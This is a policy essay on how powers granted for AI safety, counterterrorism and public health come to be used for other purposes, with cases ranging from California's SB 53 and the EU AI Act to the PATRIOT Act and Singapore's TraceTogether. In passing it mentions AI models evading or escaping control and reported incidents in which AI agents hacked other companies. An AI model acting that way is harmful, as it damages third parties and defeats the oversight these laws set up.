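# Repurposing and Mission Creep of Powers Granted for AI Safety

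## What repurposing means and which AI safety powers are at stake

Governments in the United States and Europe are acquiring powers to prevent catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence. They can demand reports from the companies that build the most capable models, examine some models before release, and restrict who may use them. Legislators have also proposed a power to shut models down. Each power has a stated purpose, usually public safety or national security. Officials do not always keep to such purposes, and there is much evidence from older security powers of how they come to be used for other purposes.

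In 2008, for example, Sweden gave its signals-intelligence agency, the FRA, a mandate to collect traffic from the fibre-optic cables that cross its borders. After a fierce public reaction, the government separated military intelligence from law enforcement by limiting the FRA to foreign threats and barring the police and the security service from directing its searches. Both gained the right to direct searches in 2013, as the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi recounts in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). To compensate, the law barred police agencies from receiving intelligence on matters already under criminal investigation. In 2019 a weaker rule replaced that bar, allowing the agencies to receive the material but not to use it within the investigation.

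### Repurposing, mission creep and function creep

Repurposing is the use of a power, or of a body of data, for a purpose other than the one given when it was created, and it can happen through a single decision. Mission creep is the gradual growth of the tasks that an agency or a power covers, with or without a change in the law. Soldiers also use the term. In *Mission Creep*, French (2012) describes asking military chaplains to identify the mission in Iraq and hearing that there was none, or that it kept changing.

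Function creep is the same process in a data system, where data collected for one purpose come to serve another. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. Koops defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The "proper activity" is what the system is for. The change alters the kind of thing the system does but looks like more of the same. In Koops's account, function creep differs from innovation because people do not sufficiently acknowledge that the change calls for discussion. A new use can therefore be worthwhile and still count as function creep if nobody had that discussion.

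An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, and that function creep is how they normally work rather than an exception. Which view is right affects the choice of remedy. A duty to announce and debate new uses should catch much of the creep if it results from inattention, but collecting less data is safer if stored data ordinarily gets put to new uses.

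Koops's definition covers data systems, but many AI safety powers are legal powers that don't involve a database. The idea still applies fairly well, because a legal power also has a proper activity, which the statute usually states. Legal powers do tend to produce more records than data systems, such as orders, rules and court filings, but they produce fewer when officials act by private letter or informal request.

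### Four routes away from the original purpose

Officials can stretch an old power to cover AI. Export controls and wartime production laws predate language models by decades, so the legislators who wrote them set no limits with AI in mind. The new use may still fit the law's original purpose, as when a law meant to keep dangerous technology from hostile states is applied to a model, but nobody debated how far the law should reach.

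They can also use an AI safety power for another purpose. If a company reports that one of its models escaped its control, the report would interest a prosecutor with an unrelated case, or an industry ministry deciding which firm to favour.

Sometimes a power keeps its purpose but applies to more cases. Many AI laws apply above a threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If the threshold stays fixed, these laws cover more models as developers use more compute. Naarttijärvi describes a related process, safeguard rollback, in which a power's aim stays largely the same while the limits on it weaken. Proponents of a rollback usually argue that the safeguards make the power less effective, but safeguards are partly meant to do that.

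The remaining route is for another government to copy the law, keep its safety language, and use the powers for its own ends, such as against its critics. Copying alone is little evidence of this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's frontier AI law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Those states share California's purpose.

It is different from all of these when a legislature openly extends an agency's powers. New York's RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banking and insurance, authority over large AI developers, including, as the law firm Alston & Bird points out, those outside financial services. The department may seem an odd choice, but the legislature gave it this new field in a single public vote.

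Repurposing also differs from plain illegality. If an official in California leaked a confidential safety report to the developer's competitor, that would break the law's rules on access, and courts and prosecutors would deal with it. Repurposing is often harder to deal with because the text of the law permits it.

Function creep is hardest to distinguish from open extension, and Sweden is a borderline case. Its surveillance powers grew through public legislation, yet Naarttijärvi still counts the growth as function creep, partly because of how the government presented a 2007 law on preventive surveillance. The government argued that the law was no real departure, citing a 1970s act that had applied to at most a handful of foreigners a year. Koops's definition helps separate function creep from open extension. An extension is open when lawmakers acknowledge that they are changing what the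 power is for, so publishing a bill that presents the change as routine is not enough.

### The powers that exist or are proposed in December 2026

A few technical terms recur in these laws. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Statutes usually identify these models by their training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Model weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts. They help determine how a model turns input into output, so anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model. A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to do something its safeguards should block.

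The powers themselves differ a good deal in legal standing:

- A general power to shut models down exists in the United States only in bills: California's governor vetoed one version in 2024, later state laws dropped the idea, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think-tank survey of frontier AI rules, and the AI Kill Switch Act is a federal proposal.
- Pre-release review is executive practice, built on a voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026 and on agreements between five developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing body.
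- Reporting duties are law in California, New York and Illinois, although the New York and Illinois acts take effect only in 2027.
- Security designations rest on procurement law, which lets the government exclude a supplier it considers dangerous; the Trump administration called Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, during a dispute over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Michael Gregory, a philosopher, discusses in the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion* (2026).
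- Export licences rest on existing law as well, and on 12 June 2026 the government issued an export-control directive blocking non-citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.
- The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models are law, under the European Union's AI Act, and became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

No US federal statute yet specifically governs frontier models. That leaves much to the executive, and observers disagree about what it has built. CSIS treats the June framework as voluntary and judges that the administration is still deregulatory, within limits. The administration also restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the result de facto licensing, in which companies need official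 consent to release a model although no law requires a licence.

ARI's remedy is more formal power. It wants mandatory standards and a defined procedure for pausing or prohibiting a model, so that the consequences do not depend on "political whims". Formal rules can also help guard against repurposing, because it is hard to hold a practice to its purpose when no agreed text states what that purpose was.

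#### Three state laws that collect information

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, gives the state no power to approve, block or withdraw a model. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

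The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The definition is specific enough for a court or a journalist to judge later uses against it.

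The rules on sharing are much looser. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. SB 53 sets no limit on what the recipients may do with the reports, and it exempts them from California's public records law, so outsiders would have trouble noticing a new use. Function creep could happen without anyone breaching the act, though other laws might still prevent it.

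New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. They differ mainly in deadlines, audits and fines, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
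| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California and New York also differ in who can change the rules, which matters more for mission creep. California's Department of Technology reviews the key definitions each year and recommends changes, but only the Legislature can adopt them. New York's amended act gives the Department of Financial Services "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A regulator with that authority can respond faster to a technology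 that changes every few months, but it can also add to developers' obligations, within the statute's limits, without another legislative vote.

#### The European Commission's powers

The Commission's AI Office holds the broadest set of powers now in force. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) covers them article by article. Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model directly, with access that may extend to source code. Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 adds fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal from the European market is the closest power to a shutdown in any of these laws, although it would not stop the model from running elsewhere.

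The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. The mildest of these powers is the formal request for information. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026).

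European AI safety rules also have wider purposes than American ones. CSIS notes that the code of practice accompanying the AI Act covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, which no current US state law on frontier models covers. An official who pressed a developer about a model's influence on voters would be straying from the purpose of SB 53, but an EU official who did the same could plausibly claim to be doing the job. A wide purpose leaves less room for repurposing in the strict sense, but this is only partly an advantage, because the power covers more conduct from the start.

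### Four questions for every case

Cases as far apart as Swedish cable surveillance and American export controls become comparable when one asks the same things of each:

1. What was the power for?
2. What did officials use it for?
3. Did its text allow that use?
4. What stopped it, if anything did?

These questions can already be applied to a case under the AI Act. The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents the investigation as the first test of the rules. The power exists to control serious risks from the most advanced models, and the investigation seems to serve that end, so the first two answers match. The third answer is unsettled because lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents, as *‘AI must remain under human direction’*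 (Constantin, 2026) reports. On the fourth question, nothing has stopped the investigation so far. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could begin in December, and on 6 December the companies' replies were still under assessment.

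## Counterterrorism powers used for ordinary policing

Critics in the United States and Britain have long accused officials of using terrorism laws against drug dealers, protesters and parents choosing a school. They are usually right that the laws were used this way, but less often right that officials exceeded them, because several of these statutes covered ordinary crime or other harms from the start.

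### Secret searches under section 213

Federal agents who search a home in the United States must normally leave a copy of the warrant and a receipt for anything they take. Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which became law in October 2001, lets a judge postpone that notice if there is reasonable cause to believe that giving it immediately might, for example, endanger someone, prompt a suspect to flee or seriously jeopardise the investigation. The first delay can last 30 days, or longer if the facts justify it. The government calls these delayed-notice warrants, and critics call them "sneak and peek" warrants. If the judge also allows a seizure, agents sometimes stage a burglary to explain the missing goods.

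The Bush administration presented the act as a way to stop terrorists before they struck, but section 213 applied to all criminal investigations. Representative Jerrold Nadler, whose New York district included the World Trade Center site, asked what secret searches in all criminal investigations had to do with terrorism. Senator Orrin Hatch told critics that courts already allowed the practice and the bill only codified it. *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (Witmer-Rich, 2014) recounts this debate and notes that legislators had dropped a delayed-notice provision from drug legislation a year earlier. Section 213 therefore looks more like a general policing power that passed because of a terrorist attack than a counterterrorism power that later spread to drug cases.

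Judges received 16,987 requests for new delayed-notice search warrants in fiscal 2023 and denied 73 of them, according to U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*. Drug cases accounted for 72 percent, fraud for 6 percent and weapons for 5 percent.

| Fiscal year | New warrants | Share for drugs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | about 25 | – | Witmer-Rich |
| 2006 | 174 | 75% | Witmer-Rich |
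| 2012 | 5,601 | – | Witmer-Rich |
| 2019 | about 18,000 | 72% | U.S. Courts |
| 2020 | about 19,500 | 71% | U.S. Courts |
| 2021 | about 19,600 | – | U.S. Courts |
| 2022 | 18,229 | 71% | U.S. Courts |
| 2023 | 16,987 | 72% | U.S. Courts |

The counts for 2019 to 2021 are estimates, calculated by dividing the number of warrants with a 30-day delay by their share of the total. The last two rows count requests rather than warrants granted, but judges refuse so few that the difference is almost zero.

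Few delayed-notice search warrants involve terrorism. Witmer-Rich found that terrorism's share ranged from zero to 1.4 percent between 2006 and 2011. EFF, a digital-rights group, found that 51 of 11,129 requests in 2013 were for terrorism cases, though that total appears to include extensions of earlier warrants.

The growth is harder to interpret. Witmer-Rich warns that the reports probably mix physical searches of homes with GPS tracking, phone location data and email searches, and that police used to do some of this without a warrant. Part of the rise may therefore reflect more judicial control rather than more secret searching. The published totals don't show how many homes agents secretly entered.

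Nothing has stopped the use of section 213 in drug cases. Several other parts of the act had sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, but section 213 had none. Senator Russell Feingold proposed adding one in 2003, along with a seven-day limit on the delay. When Congress renewed the act's expiring parts, it adopted only the reporting requirement from Feingold's bill, which is why yearly figures exist. Congress also replaced the original "reasonable period" for the first delay with a 30-day limit.

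### How "relevant" came to cover almost all phone records

Section 215 of the same act let the FBI obtain "any tangible thing", including business records, for terrorism and foreign intelligence investigations. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) explains that the section also lowered the standard the bureau had to meet. The records had to be relevant to an authorised investigation, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, had to approve each order.

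According to David Medine, chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting phone records in bulk in late 2001 on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the government persuaded the surveillance court to approve the collection under section 215 (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). Telephone companies then had to hand over nearly all their calling records every day. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

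The government argued that a complete set of telephone records was relevant, even though almost none of the records concerned a terrorist, because terrorists use telephones and analysts can find a suspect's unknown contacts only by searching the complete set. Government lawyers added that courts had sometimes ordered companies to produce whole databases in civil suits and grand jury investigations.

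The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) examined those precedents and found that the facts of the case had limited the request in every one. Investigators who suspect a doctor of fraud may demand a wide range of that doctor's records, but the suspicion gives them no reason to demand every other doctor's. The government's reasoning had no comparable limit. Terrorists also open bank accounts, book hotels and borrow library books, so the same reasoning would make everyone's bank, hotel and library records relevant too.

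The board found that the programme also broke the statute because the records had no link to a specific FBI investigation when the companies supplied them, because section 215 did not provide for daily delivery of new records, and because it authorised the FBI, not the NSA, to collect them. A federal judge in New York had accepted the government's reading of the statute a month earlier, and two of the board's five members disagreed with parts of its analysis.

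Secrecy helped keep this interpretation in place for seven years. The surveillance court did not write an opinion explaining it until August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme. By then Congress had twice extended section 215 without changing its text. The board rejected the argument that these extensions amounted to approval of the interpretation, partly because the public could not have known what its representatives were approving.

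Yet section 215 is a poor example of a counterterrorism power being used for ordinary policing. The board saw no evidence that the NSA used the records for anything except counterterrorism. The stated purpose stayed the same, but the scope grew from particular records to nearly everyone's. An analyst could start a search only from a number that one of 22 designated officials reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism, but could then follow its contacts through three steps. If each number has 100 contacts, three steps can reach about a million numbers. The board warned that collecting records on this scale creates a risk of mission creep, and it found little benefit to offset that risk. It could not identify any threat to the United States where the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation.

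The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2015 that bulk collection exceeded what section 215 allowed, as ZwillGen's *3 Lapsed USA PATRIOT Act Amendments* notes. Congress banned bulk collection under the section the same year. The expanded provision expired on 15 March 2020, though Congress never decided to end it. Lawmakers were busy with coronavirus relief, according to GBH's *With Old GOP Consensus Changed, Senate Set to Resume Debate on FISA* (2020), and the House went home without passing the Senate's 77-day extension, EFF reported. An exception covers investigations already under way, and the U.S. Department of Justice confirmed that the surveillance court still granted some orders under it after the lapse. S. 3893, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would set an end date for the exception.

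### Poole council and the British surveillance act

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 was a general surveillance statute, though newspapers often called it an anti-terrorism law. It allowed surveillance on grounds ranging from national security to public health and tax collection. By 2008 local councils could use covert surveillance only to prevent or detect crime or to prevent disorder. The crime did not have to be serious, so some councils used it to watch for littering and dog fouling.

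Early that year, officers of Poole Borough Council in Dorset secretly followed Jenny Paton, her partner and their three children for about three weeks to check whether the family lived in the catchment area of a popular school, which they did. Paton complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about covert surveillance. In 2010 the tribunal ruled that the surveillance had no proper purpose under the act, was unnecessary, and breached the family's right to private life.

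The most famous British example of a misused "terror law" therefore went beyond what the law allowed. Many less famous uses, such as secretly filming people who dumped rubbish, were within the law, so the tribunal's ruling could not end them. Parliament addressed those through the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which required councils to get a magistrate's approval before using covert surveillance. A separate order that year limited such surveillance mainly to offences that carry at least six months in prison, with an exception for selling alcohol or tobacco to children.

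### Stop and search under section 44

Section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 let a senior police officer authorise searches throughout an area if this seemed "expedient" for preventing terrorism. Constables there could stop anyone and search for articles connected with terrorism, without suspecting the person of anything. An authorisation lasted up to 28 days, but police could renew it, and London's Metropolitan Police did so continuously from 2001 for the whole city.

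In September 2003 police used the power to search Kevin Gillan, a student on his way to protest against an arms fair in London, and Pennie Quinton, a journalist there to film the protest. Both lost in the British courts. In January 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* that the searches had violated their right to private life. The court held that the power was too broad and its safeguards too weak, since an officer could act on a hunch alone.

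The judgment cites official figures showing that searches rose from 33,177 in 2004/05 to 117,278 in 2007/08. Lord Carlile, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, had found that none of the many thousands of searches had related to a terrorism offence. In 2009/10 police in Great Britain searched 101,248 people under section 44 and arrested 506, none of them for terrorism. The police argued that random searches deter attackers, which cannot be disproved from arrest figures because a successful deterrent produces no arrests. But Lord Carlile also reported searches of people who could not realistically have been terrorists, and those searches are unlikely to have deterred anyone.

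Section 44 had a narrow purpose, unlike the surveillance act or section 213, but that purpose failed as a limit because police did not have to connect individual searches to it. In July 2010, after the judgment, Theresa May, then home secretary, told police to stop using the power on people they did not suspect. A tighter power, section 47A, replaced it in 2011, and Parliament formally repealed section 44 in 2012. Under section 47A, a senior officer must reasonably suspect that an act of terrorism will take place and judge that the searches are necessary to prevent it. Police in Northern Ireland did not use section 47A in 2024, according to UK government statistics.

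### The Landsbanki freezing order

When Iceland's banks collapsed in October 2008, about 300,000 British savers had money in Icesave, an online service run by the Icelandic bank Landsbanki. The Treasury froze the bank's British assets on 8 October under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. The order outraged Icelanders, who thought Britain was treating an ally as a terrorist.

The relevant part of the act does not require any link to terrorism. The Treasury can freeze assets if it reasonably believes that a foreign government, or someone resident abroad, has acted or is likely to act "to the detriment of the United Kingdom's economy". Parliament carried that test over from a 1964 law. One can dispute whether the danger from Landsbanki justified a freeze, but the act's wording allowed the Treasury to impose one. The Treasury revoked the order in June 2009.

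The fault, if there was one, was in the drafting. Parliament put a general economic power into an act with "anti-terrorism" in its title, and few people outside government expected it to be used for economic purposes. An AI safety act could repeat this if its title and preamble covered catastrophic risk but one clause let ministers act against any threat to the economy. Officials could later use that clause in a trade dispute and still be acting within its terms.

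### The defence of ordinary uses

The Bush administration openly defended its use of section 213 against drug dealers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Delayed Notice Search Warrants* (2004) describes the tool as vital for investigations of all kinds. In one of its examples, from March 2004, a car carrying drugs crossed from Canada into the United States near Buffalo, and agents followed it. When the driver stopped at a restaurant, one agent drove the car away with a duplicate key while others scattered broken glass to suggest a theft. They found 30,000 ecstasy tablets in a hidden compartment. The wider investigation stayed secret until the end of the month, when police arrested more than 130 people.

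The department chose its own examples, so they show that secrecy sometimes makes such a difference, but not how often. The claim that legislators foresaw these uses is also sound, given objections like Nadler's. Representative Bobby Scott complained that a bill limited to terrorism could have passed weeks earlier, and Congress voted for section 213 after hearing that it covered all crime.

The department's claim that section 213 "merely codified" existing authority was weaker. The department itself acknowledged that two federal appeals courts had limited the first delay to seven days in most cases, though a third had accepted 45. The statute now ordinarily allows 30 days, and in 2023 judges set a 30-day delay in 65 percent of the warrants they granted. Witmer-Rich adds that Congress had at least two competing standards available and chose the less demanding one.

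The defence is generally strongest where someone independent checks each use. A judge must find probable cause before any section 213 search, but a constable using section 44 needed no reason. That may help explain why Congress has only narrowed section 213, while Parliament repealed section 44. The people affected probably matter too, since drug suspects have fewer supporters in a legislature than parents or journalists do.

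### Domestic terrorism directives and civil society groups

Americans are currently disputing which groups officials may treat as terrorists. On 22 September 2025 President Trump signed an order designating Antifa, a loose label for militant anti-fascists, as a domestic terrorist organisation. Three days later he issued a memorandum, known as NSPM-7, directing the country's joint terrorism task forces to investigate political violence and the funders and staff of organisations that sponsor or aid it.

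The administration's memorandum attributes recent attacks, including the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk that month and attacks on immigration officers, to organised, funded campaigns. On this view, investigators should trace the funding as they would for any criminal network. FBI director Kash Patel said at a White House meeting in October 2025 that officials were mapping the networks through their financial crimes.

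Critics point out that the memorandum also lists "anti-capitalism" and "extremism on migration, race, and gender" among the common threads in the violence, although people may lawfully hold such views. Protect Democracy Project's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over government records, alleges that the administration is using the directives to punish political opponents. According to the complaint, the White House has named targets including George Soros's Open Society Foundations, the fundraising platform ActBlue and Jewish Voice for Peace, without publishing evidence that any of them took part in a crime. It also cites press reports that Justice Department officials told several prosecutors' offices to plan investigations of Soros's foundation. These are one side's allegations, but the head of DonorsTrust, a conservative philanthropic organisation, has warned the administration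 against investigating left-wing groups without evidence of wrongdoing.

Federal law has a procedure for designating foreign terrorist organisations but none for domestic ones, so the Antifa order has little legal force by itself. The task forces' ordinary powers matter more, and they extend to people who knowingly fund violence. An investigation of a funder counts as repurposing if it began with the group's opinions rather than evidence of a crime, but outsiders can rarely tell which without internal records.

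Courts have yet to settle much of this. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated foreign groups even training in peaceful methods, but the majority said it was not suggesting that Congress could extend the ban to domestic organisations. Protect Democracy's lawsuit will not answer that question, because the group is suing only for documents from six federal agencies. The Justice Department told the group in November 2025 that it had found no relevant records, and Protect Democracy argues that the search was inadequate.

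## Health and safety data used for criminal investigation

Police in many countries can use their general powers to demand any record that may help solve a crime, including safety data. A health agency that builds a new database therefore also creates a new source of evidence, unless the law exempts it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the governments of Singapore and Western Australia collected data that they promised only contact tracers would use, but police in both places already had the legal power to obtain it.

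### Singapore's TraceTogether programme

TraceTogether, which Singapore launched in March 2020, used Bluetooth to record which other users a person had been near. Each phone encrypted its own record and deleted entries after 25 days, and the health ministry obtained the record only if the user tested positive. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said in a parliamentary reply on 5 June that the data was "only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme*, 2020). He repeated the assurance at a press conference three days later, according to Lay's *Wearable TraceTogether tokens have no internet connectivity* (2020).

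The assurance was already wrong. Mothership (2021), a Singaporean news site, reported that police had asked for TraceTogether data in May while investigating the murder of Tay Rui Hao, a 38-year-old jogger stabbed near a bus stop in Punggol Field Road on 10 May. Section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code let police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and nobody had exempted the app. The police learned nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app.

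Balakrishnan discovered the mistake in late October 2020, after a member of the public asked whether he was certain that police could not use the data in murder cases. He and his cabinet colleagues then debated whether to exempt the data, Mothership reported, but the public heard nothing for more than two months. Meanwhile the government was pressing people to join TraceTogether. It announced in October that they would need it to check in at public venues, and adoption passed 70 percent by December, according to Huang, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools*.

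A member of Parliament eventually asked the question formally. On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, confirmed in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021) that police could obtain the data. The next day, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021), Balakrishnan admitted that he "had not thought of" the code. He also defended the power, arguing that police could already obtain bank and phone records and that it would be unreasonable to put any class of data beyond their reach when lives were at stake.

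The government introduced a law within a month. The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) allowed police to seek tracing data only for seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping, rape and drug crimes punishable by death. An official who used the data for anything else risked a fine of S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. People could refuse an unlawful request, and ministers could not add offences by regulation. Some members of Parliament wanted a longer list. Closing the debate, Tan agreed that the data would help solve other crimes, such as molestation, but declined to add them.

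The law reduced what police could do but made permanent an exception that the public had been told would not exist. The opposition Workers' Party (2021) argued that the government could have avoided the furore by being clear from the start. Ministers kept the law's other main promise, to delete the data, when they closed the programme. By 1 February 2024 the government had deleted all the tracing data except that from the Punggol Field case, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). Police will keep that data, which did not help the investigation, indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence.

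### The effect on trust and use

Few people left TraceTogether after the disclosure. In the first month, 350 people asked the government to delete their data and 390,000 joined. By the end of April 2021, 1,155 people had asked to leave a programme with 4.9 million users, according to Balakrishnan's *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021).

These figures are weak evidence of trust, because the government was making TraceTogether a condition of entering shops and restaurants. They also miss anyone who kept the app but disabled it. Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring opinion by interviewing 4,097 people at a Singapore hospital between July 2020 and February 2021 and scoring the words they used to describe their concerns about contact-tracing technology. The average score was lowest in January 2021, when the police story broke, even as reported use kept rising. These scores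 are a crude measure from one hospital, but they suggest that people trusted the programme less and kept using it because they had to.

### Luca in Mainz and the Australian apps

German law, unlike Singapore's, already barred the police from using this kind of data. Restaurants and bars used a private app called Luca to log their guests' visits, and health offices could use the records only to trace infections. DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) explains that the data was encrypted and that both the venue and the local health office had to agree before anyone could read it.

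In November 2021 a man died after a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz, and police wanted to find witnesses. At their request, the health office reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant to release guest data from the Luca contact-tracing app, according to Murphy's *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022). Investigators contacted 21 guests. After the press found out, prosecutors promised not to use the data further, and the state's data protection commissioner opened proceedings. The encryption had worked as designed, but protecting the data also depended on the health office refusing such requests. Luca's developers said that law enforcement often asked them for data too, and that they routinely refused.

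When Western Australia launched its SafeWA check-in app in late 2020, Premier Mark McGowan wrote that only authorised contact tracers would have access to the data, as the Australian Times recounts, but this promise had no legal force. Police obtained check-in records while investigating serious crimes, including the murder of Nick Martin, a motorcycle gang leader. McGowan's government asked them to stop. They refused, and the police commissioner pointed out that access was lawful unless a statute expressly forbade it, according to iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*. In June 2021 the government introduced a bill to forbid police access.

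An audit helped bring the practice to light. In March 2021 the state's Auditor General asked the health department how it used the data, and the department disclosed the police orders. ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times* reports that the government acknowledged two instances of access, but the auditor found three.

Australia's federal government had avoided this problem with its own app, COVIDSafe. In May 2020 Parliament amended the Privacy Act to make it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use the app's data for almost anything except contact tracing. The ban overrode other laws, so police could not use their general powers to get the data. It did not cover the states' check-in apps, which collected far more useful information. COVIDSafe found very few cases that human tracers had missed, so there was never as much pressure to get around the ban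 as there would have been if the app had been a rich source of evidence.

### Eurodac

The European Union repurposed its Eurodac fingerprint database over a much longer period. It started the database in 2003 to work out which member state was responsible for an asylum claim. Under a 2013 regulation, national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, have been able to search it since July 2015 in cases of terrorism or other serious crime, but only after trying other fingerprint databases.

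Peter Hustinx, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, had objected that the data's existence did not by itself justify a new use with serious consequences for the people whose data was held. Asylum seekers cannot refuse to give fingerprints. If one of them leaves a print at a crime scene, police may find a match, whereas a citizen with no criminal record usually isn't in any comparable database.

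Eurodac is closer to open extension than to function creep in Koops's sense, because EU legislators changed its purpose in public. That openness did not prevent further expansion. A 2024 regulation, set to apply from June 2026, adds facial images, lowers the minimum age for collecting data from 14 to six, and gives the system a wider role in controlling irregular migration.

### Keeping contact data on phones

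Apple and Google designed a contact-tracing system that left health authorities with almost nothing to hand over. Each phone broadcasts random codes that change every few minutes, and nearby phones store the codes they receive. A user who tests positive can upload the keys that generated their phone's recent codes. Every other phone downloads those keys, checks them against its stored codes and warns its owner if there is a match. The central server holds keys from infected users' phones, but no record of who met whom.

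TraceTogether and the Apple and Google system both stored data on phones, but that was not enough by itself to stop a government from identifying contacts. The important difference was that Singapore's government held the registration details linking TraceTogether's codes to people. Police could order someone to hand over a phone, and the government could then identify the contacts recorded on it. Under the Apple and Google system, investigators with one phone would find codes they could not readily match to names unless they also had the other person's phone.

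The information that would have made Corona-Warn-App data useful to detectives was also information that health authorities needed. An official letter published by FragDenStaat (2021), a German freedom-of-information platform, explains that health offices could not use the national app for contact tracing because it collected no personal contact details. Officials could not use it to telephone people at risk, check that they had isolated, or reconstruct how an outbreak had spread. Luca, by contrast, connected directly to the health offices' software.

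### What AI safety rules collect

AI safety rules have so far gathered much less information about ordinary people than contact tracing did. Governments mainly receive incident reports, and California's law, as noted earlier, does not limit what agencies may do with those reports once officials share them. Federal law imposed no equivalent duty to report incidents in September 2026, according to Merken and Scarcella's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) notes that a House bill introduced in June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities.

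A report of a cyberattack may well identify the user who carried it out. Giving the report to a prosecutor would usually serve the law's purpose, but using it to investigate the user's taxes would not. Companies also have reason to write less candidly if they expect prosecutors to read everything, which would make the reports less useful for safety.

Model weights raise a different problem, because an agency that obtained them for safety testing could also use them for surveillance or military work. Weights are not files on individuals, though models can memorise some personal details from their training data. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to hand over weights. Testers can often work through access that the developer controls, without receiving a copy.

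Chatbot usage logs are the closest equivalent to contact-tracing records. They can include what people asked about their health, their politics or their crimes. AI companies hold these logs, partly to detect abuse, and police can seek them through ordinary legal process. A safety law that made companies keep logs for longer would give police more data to request, even if no regulator received a copy.

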